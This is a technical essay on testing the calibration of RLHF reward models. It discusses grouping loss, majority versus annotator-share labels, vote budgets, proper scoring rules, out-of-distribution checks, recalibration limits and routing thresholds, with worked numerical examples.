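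The rank-based meaning of calibration is the furthest from confidence. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) define an answer's calibrated reward as the chance that it outscores a random answer to the same prompt from a reference language model, counting ties as half. To test a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data, they had the reference model write 100 answers to each of 10 prompts and plotted the answers' scores against their ranks. On most prompts the points strayed from the diagonal, by amounts that differed between prompts. They conclude that reward models are typically miscalibrated.

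If the quality of the answers follows a bell curve, even a reward model with perfectly accurate log-odds produces an S-shaped plot, so this plot is not evidence that the win probabilities are wrong. A model whose scores lay on the diagonal could never have a gap above 1, or a win probability above 73%. Balashankar and colleagues also prove that the ranks stay the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the scores, so the ranks can't show whether the gaps are too large.

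Differences in rank don't measure confidence either. Ranks run from 0 to 1, so if all the reference answers to a prompt score between 4.0 and 4.1, the best and worst are almost 1 apart in rank, but their score gap of 0.1 gives a win probability of 52%. The ranks were meant to put every prompt on the same scale for reinforcement learning. Language models trained on them did as well as or better than models trained with competing methods, according to a larger reward model.

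### Why a pooled test is not enough

Most researchers test whether win probabilities match frequencies. A reward model can pass that test perfectly and, as noted earlier, still be wrong on every pair. Suppose it gives one answer a gap of 1.39, or a win probability of 0.80, on each of 1,000 pairs:

| Pairs | Win probability | Annotator share | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.15 too low |
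| 300 (contested) | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.35 too high |
| All 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

All the predictions fall into one bin, where the observed frequency is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.80. The ECE is therefore zero, although most annotators prefer the other answer on the contested pairs.

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, study this kind of error, known as grouping loss. It arises when a model gives the same probability to cases whose true probabilities differ. It is one of three parts of the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability p and the outcome y (1 if an annotator picks the answer and 0 if not):

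$$\mathbb{E}[(p-y)^2] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(p-c)^2]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(c-q)^2]}_{\text{grouping}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]}_{\text{irreducible}}$$

Here q is the true share on a pair, and c is the average of q over all pairs with the same p. In the example, the three parts are 0, 0.0525 and 0.1075, which add up to 0.16. A model that gave the true share on every pair would score 0.1075.

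Grouping loss is hard to measure because nobody knows the true shares. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show how to find part of it by dividing cases with the same predicted probability into groups and comparing the observed frequencies. Suppose 500 of the pairs have short prompts and 500 have long ones, and that 50 of the short-prompt pairs and 250 of the long-prompt pairs are contested. The average shares are then 0.90 and 0.70. Each differs from the pooled share of 0.80 by 0.10, so the comparison reveals 0.10², or 0.01, of the 0.0525 grouping loss.

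A better choice of groups might reveal more differences, but finding none between groups doesn't rule out differences within them. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) makes the same point with coins. A calibrated predictor may give heads a 50% chance because the coin is fair, or because the predictor can't distinguish two coins with opposite biases.

### Majority labels and the ideal model

The choice of label can also mislead. The table compares the model above with an ideal model that gives the true annotator share for every pair.

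| Measure | 0.80 on every pair | True share on every pair |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the annotator share | 0.21 | 0 |
| Brier score against random annotators | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| ECE against random annotators | 0 | 0 |
| ECE against the majority's choice | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The ideal model has the larger calibration error when measured against majority labels. It predicts the majority's choice every time, so its accuracy is 100%, but it gives that choice an average win probability of only 0.83. A developer who tried to reduce this error would have to push the probabilities towards 1 and away from the share of annotators who made that choice.

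Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, found this effect in real votes. Their task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The dataset, ChaosNLI, has 100 votes on each item. An "oracle" that simply returned the observed vote shares had an ECE of 0.25 against the majority label. RoBERTa, a language model trained for the task, had an ECE of 0.14, although its probabilities were on average 0.26 away from the vote shares. (This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences over the three labels. With only two possible choices, it is the difference between the win probability and the annotator share.)

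The dataset's makers selected items with borderline agreement, so the oracle's ECE would be lower on more ordinary data. The paper's title is also broader than its result. The oracle would have an ECE of about zero if the standard were a random annotator's vote instead of the majority vote. That change would solve the problem of the wrong label but not of pooling, so Baan and colleagues recommend measuring the distance on each item.

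### The target and the labels

The first step in a sound test is to choose a target and a population. Labels for correctness must come from something that settles the answer, such as a checked calculation, while labels for the share of annotators who prefer a response must come from people drawn from a stated group. Baan and colleagues warn that shares from one population may not hold for another, and that a single set of votes can mix subgroups with different preferences.

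Training data doesn't label what a reward model lacks knowledge about, but a developer can test a measure of this by leaving a topic out of training and then adding comparisons on it. The measure should start high on that topic and fall as comparisons are added, while staying low on familiar topics, even for pairs that people disagree about. The reward gap can't be expected to pass this test, for the reasons given earlier.

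For annotator share, the next step is to collect votes on each pair from several annotators who can't see one another's choices, with the order of the answers varied and ties allowed. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) also proposes checking whether people stay consistent over time and when the wording or order changes. It divides the variance in ratings into a part due to inconsistency and a part due to stable differences between people.

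Suppose everyone has a stable preference but makes a careless choice 10% of the time. People who judge the same pair twice will contradict themselves 18% of the time. If 75% really prefer the long necklace reply, it will get 70% of the votes, and a developer who knows the error rate can calculate the true 75%. But people who are indifferent also contradict themselves, so discarding the votes of inconsistent annotators could remove real indifference as well as carelessness.

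Substitutes for human votes need checking too. Li and colleagues estimated most of their vote shares by asking Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to choose between answers while playing randomly selected personas. These votes can test how well a judge matches the simulated population, whose members may disagree with each other more or less than real people do. Ratings of preference strength aren't a substitute for votes either. Khorasani and colleagues say their check on held-out annotators supports the relevance of strength labels but doesn't show that the labels are calibrated as confidence.

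### How many labels to collect

To fix a share to within a margin of error e with 95% confidence takes about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,q(1-q)}{e^2}$$

votes. For an evenly split pair and a margin of 0.1, this is 96 votes. Few developers can afford that for every pair, but they can estimate the average share over many pairs with far fewer votes on each. The table shows five ways to spend 1,000 votes on pairs like those in the example, where 70% have a share of 0.95 and 30% have a share of 0.45.

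| Pairs | Votes on each | Margin for the average share | Margin for one evenly split pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | ±2.5 points | no useful estimate |
| 500 | 2 | ±2.9 points | no useful estimate |
| 200 | 5 | ±3.8 points | ±44 points |
| 100 | 10 | ±4.9 points | ±31 points |
| 10 | 100 | ±14 points | ±10 points |

Single votes give the most precise average, but detecting the grouping loss takes two votes on each pair. If every pair had a share of 0.80, two random annotators would agree 68% of the time. In the example, they agree on 90.5% of the uncontested pairs and 50.5% of the contested ones, or 78.5% overall. Half the difference between 78.5% and 68% is 0.0525, which equals the grouping loss. With 500 pairs, the margin of error on the agreement rate is about 3.6 points, so the difference would be easy to detect. This calculation requires independent votes and no ties, and it measures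 how much the shares vary without identifying which pairs are contested.

Several votes on one pair are less informative than the same number of votes on different pairs, and error margins must allow for that. Khorasani and colleagues averaged the votes within each pair before running their significance test. The same problem arises when one answer appears in many pairs. Sood (2026) forms 111,400 pairs from only 480 answers in *From Scores to Signs* and warns that treating the pairs as independent would make the results look more precise than they are.

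The best way to divide labels among prompts may differ between training and testing. Li and colleagues trained judges on either 50,000 prompts with one label each or 5,000 prompts with ten labels each. The single-label judges did better on most measures, but they were also trained with reinforcement learning instead of supervised training, so the number of prompts may not be the whole reason. For testing, Li and colleagues used 1,000 prompts with ten labels each.

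### Comparing win probabilities with votes

The developer should count each pair in both orders, for the reason given earlier. A model that reads both answers together has to judge each pair twice, because its margin may depend on the order. Li and colleagues found that one judge based on Google's Gemma model picked the same answer in both orders only 80% of the time. Training it to match the vote shares raised this to 89%.

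A plot of win probability against annotator share shows where the errors are. *RewardUQ* explains that the plot is symmetric around 0.5 when both orders of each pair are included, and that an overconfident model produces a curve flatter than the diagonal. The bins should be narrow, because errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin. If a bin contains equal numbers of pairs with win probabilities of 0.60 and 0.90, all with a true share of 0.75, the averages match even though every prediction is off by 0.15.

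The next step is to repeat the plot separately by topic, answer length and level of agreement. The length test should compare pairs where the higher-scoring answer is longer with pairs where it is shorter. A model that overvalues length will be overconfident on the first group and may be underconfident on the second, and these errors can cancel out in a plot of all pairs.

Grouping by agreement needs more care, because the same votes can't be used both to sort the pairs and to measure the share. For example, a perfect model gives 0.80 on pairs whose true share is 0.80. If each of these pairs gets four votes, the votes split on 59% of the pairs, and the average share of votes on those is 0.66. The model therefore looks overconfident by 14 points on the split pairs and underconfident on the unanimous ones. A developer can avoid this by using some of the votes to sort pairs and the rest to measure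 the share.

A proper score gives a single number for comparing models, which plots don't, and is a better choice than the ECE, which ignores grouping loss. A proper score has its best expected value when the prediction equals the true probability. The Brier score and the Bradley-Terry loss are both proper, but the Bradley-Terry loss penalizes extreme errors much more. A wrong prediction with a gap of 20 adds about 20 to the Bradley-Terry loss but at most 1 to the Brier score.

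Results from Li and colleagues show that the choice of measure can change the ranking. The table compares two versions of the Gemma judge, one with its probabilities rescaled after training (temperature scaling) and one trained by reinforcement learning with the Brier score as its reward.

| Measure | Temperature scaling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.083 | 0.088 |
| Brier score | 0.122 | 0.095 |
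| Squared distance from the vote share | 0.084 | 0.076 |
| Agreement with the majority | 80.7% | 87.1% |

The rescaled judge has a slightly better ECE, but the other judge is better on every other measure. The other judge's predictions are still far from the shares. The noise in ten votes adds at most 0.025 to the squared distance, so the typical (root-mean-square) error is between 23 and 28 percentage points.

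When each pair has few votes, squared distance is also safer than the absolute distance used by Baan and colleagues, which can favour overconfidence. If the true share is 0.70 and each pair has a single vote, predicting 0.70 gives an average absolute distance of 0.42, while predicting 1 gives 0.30. The average squared distances are 0.21 and 0.30, so the accurate prediction scores better.

To test whether gaps can identify contested pairs, the developer should measure two AUROCs, one for contested pairs against agreed pairs and one for contested pairs against ties. Zhang and colleagues' AUROCs below 0.5 were hard to interpret because their agreed pairs may have included ties. The sample must also include enough contested pairs. If 11% of the pairs are contested, the developer needs about 1,300 pairs in total to measure an AUROC near 0.5 to within 0.05.

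### Unfamiliar data and simple baselines

Good results on familiar data may not carry over to new prompts or to answers from other language models, so each change needs its own test. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a small reward model on summaries of English texts. They then translated the texts (the prompts), the summaries (the answers) or both into French, Spanish and German.

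| What they translated | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Prompts | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| Answers | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Changing the answers did more harm than changing the prompts. With translated prompts, accuracy fell but the ECE improved, so a lower ECE doesn't always indicate a better model.

The researchers found a more extreme version of this when they inserted, deleted or replaced random words in the answers. Accuracy fell faster than confidence after a few changes, but after many changes confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the original answers. A model can thus be well calibrated on garbled answers by giving every pair a gap near zero. The researchers tested only one older reward model, and the original labels may no longer be correct for heavily garbled answers.

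Reinforcement learning changes the answers that a reward model has to score, so a developer should collect new votes on the language model's answers at several points during training. If best-of-N sampling will choose the final answers, the test should include the answers it selects as well as random ones, because selection favours answers that the reward model overrates.

LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar pairs with an "energy score" calculated from both answers' scores:

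$$-\log\left(e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}\right)$$

The energy score distinguished translated examples from originals with an AUROC of 0.73 when only the answers were in another language and 0.63 when only the prompts were. It detected random word changes better than the model's confidence did. Because that confidence depends only on the gap, this is some evidence that the gap misses information about unfamiliarity. But adding a constant to every reward-model score for a prompt changes the energy score, and training doesn't determine those constants, so the energy score may work less well with another reward model.

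The last test compares the gap with simple baselines. One baseline gives every higher-scoring answer the same win probability, equal to the overall accuracy or average share. The reward model in the example with 1,000 pairs does the same, so its gaps add no information about which predictions are more likely to be right. Another baseline uses only the difference in length between the two answers. A more complicated measure of uncertainty should also have to beat the plain gap.

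Sood's data show why baselines are useful. A small language model, GPT-4.1-nano, scored the 480 answers, with GPT-5's scores as the standard. When the small model gave the two answers in a pair different scores, it ranked them correctly 73.6% of the time. But after Sood fitted a map from score differences to win probabilities, the Brier score was 0.223, only slightly better than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%.

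A smaller test compared answers to the same prompt. After Sood set aside 23 ties, the small model ranked 22 of the remaining 26 pairs correctly. It was right on all 18 pairs that involved a language model labelled "unhelpful", but on only four of the other eight.

### What recalibration can and cannot repair

Recalibration can correct a reward model whose gaps are all too large or too small by roughly the same factor. Sood suggests Platt scaling without the added constant, so that swapping the two answers turns a win probability of 0.7 into 0.3. A few hundred labels on held-out pairs may be enough to estimate the one remaining number.

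A strictly increasing map like this one preserves the order of the gaps, so the AUROC stays the same. Isotonic regression fits a rising step function, so it can turn different gaps into ties. *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) states more generally that calibrating a score after training risks losing accuracy, as measured by the Brier score, unless the score already puts cases in the same order as their true probabilities.

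Recalibration also cannot separate pairs that have the same gap. In the example with 1,000 pairs, every gap is 1.39, so any map gives all the pairs the same number. A map fitted to random annotators' votes gives 0.80, and one fitted to majority labels gives 0.70, because the majority prefers the higher-scoring answer on 700 pairs. Each map has an ECE of zero against the labels used to fit it, but neither number is close to 0.95 or 0.45.

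Baan and colleagues saw the same limit when they divided all of RoBERTa's logits by 2. The ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distance from the human vote shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Rescaling removed some of the worst errors but also left fewer items with nearly perfect predictions. They chose the factor on the test data, so one chosen on separate data would probably have done no better. In Li and colleagues' experiment, temperature scaling lowered the Gemma judge's ECE from 0.129 to 0.083 but left its agreement with the majority unchanged at 80.7%.

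A map can do better if it uses more than the gap, and Sood proposes adding features such as topic or answer length. If the 300 contested pairs were all gift questions and the other 700 were all about spelling, a separate map for each topic could give 0.45 for gifts and 0.95 for spelling, which would remove the grouping loss. It would also reverse the predicted winner on the gift questions. However, each group needs enough labels, and the features have to distinguish the pairs that the gap does not. The maps can also become inaccurate when users start asking different kinds of questions, and Sood considers keeping a map valid in use harder than fitting it.

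### Tests for particular uses

Not every use requires accurate win probabilities. Someone choosing which pairs to label, for example, only needs a score that finds useful pairs.

Routing accepts the reward model's choice when the score gap is above a threshold and sends other pairs to a better judge. It needs a limit on the error rate among accepted pairs. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) describes how to set one for language-model judges. The developer takes pairs with human labels, keeps those whose confidence is above the threshold, and uses the errors among them to calculate an upper bound on the true error rate. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, the developer needs at least 59 accepted pairs with no errors, or 93 with one error. The labelled pairs must come from the same source as the pairs the system will handle. Trying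 many thresholds on the same labels and keeping the best makes the bound too optimistic unless the calculation accounts for it.

| Use | What the gap has to do | Test required |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training pairs | Identify labels that are likely to be right | Check accuracy above the cut-off by topic and length, then compare training on the kept pairs with training on an equal number of random pairs |
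| Choosing pairs to label | Find the pairs that improve the reward model most | Label equal numbers of chosen and random pairs, retrain on each set, and compare the results on held-out data |
| Routing pairs to a better judge | Leave few errors among the accepted pairs | Set an upper bound on the error rate above the threshold, compare with random routing at the same cost, and repeat both checks on answers from the current language model |
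| Flagging disagreement | Separate contested pairs from both agreed pairs and ties | Collect several votes on each pair and measure a separate AUROC for each comparison, on familiar and unfamiliar prompts |
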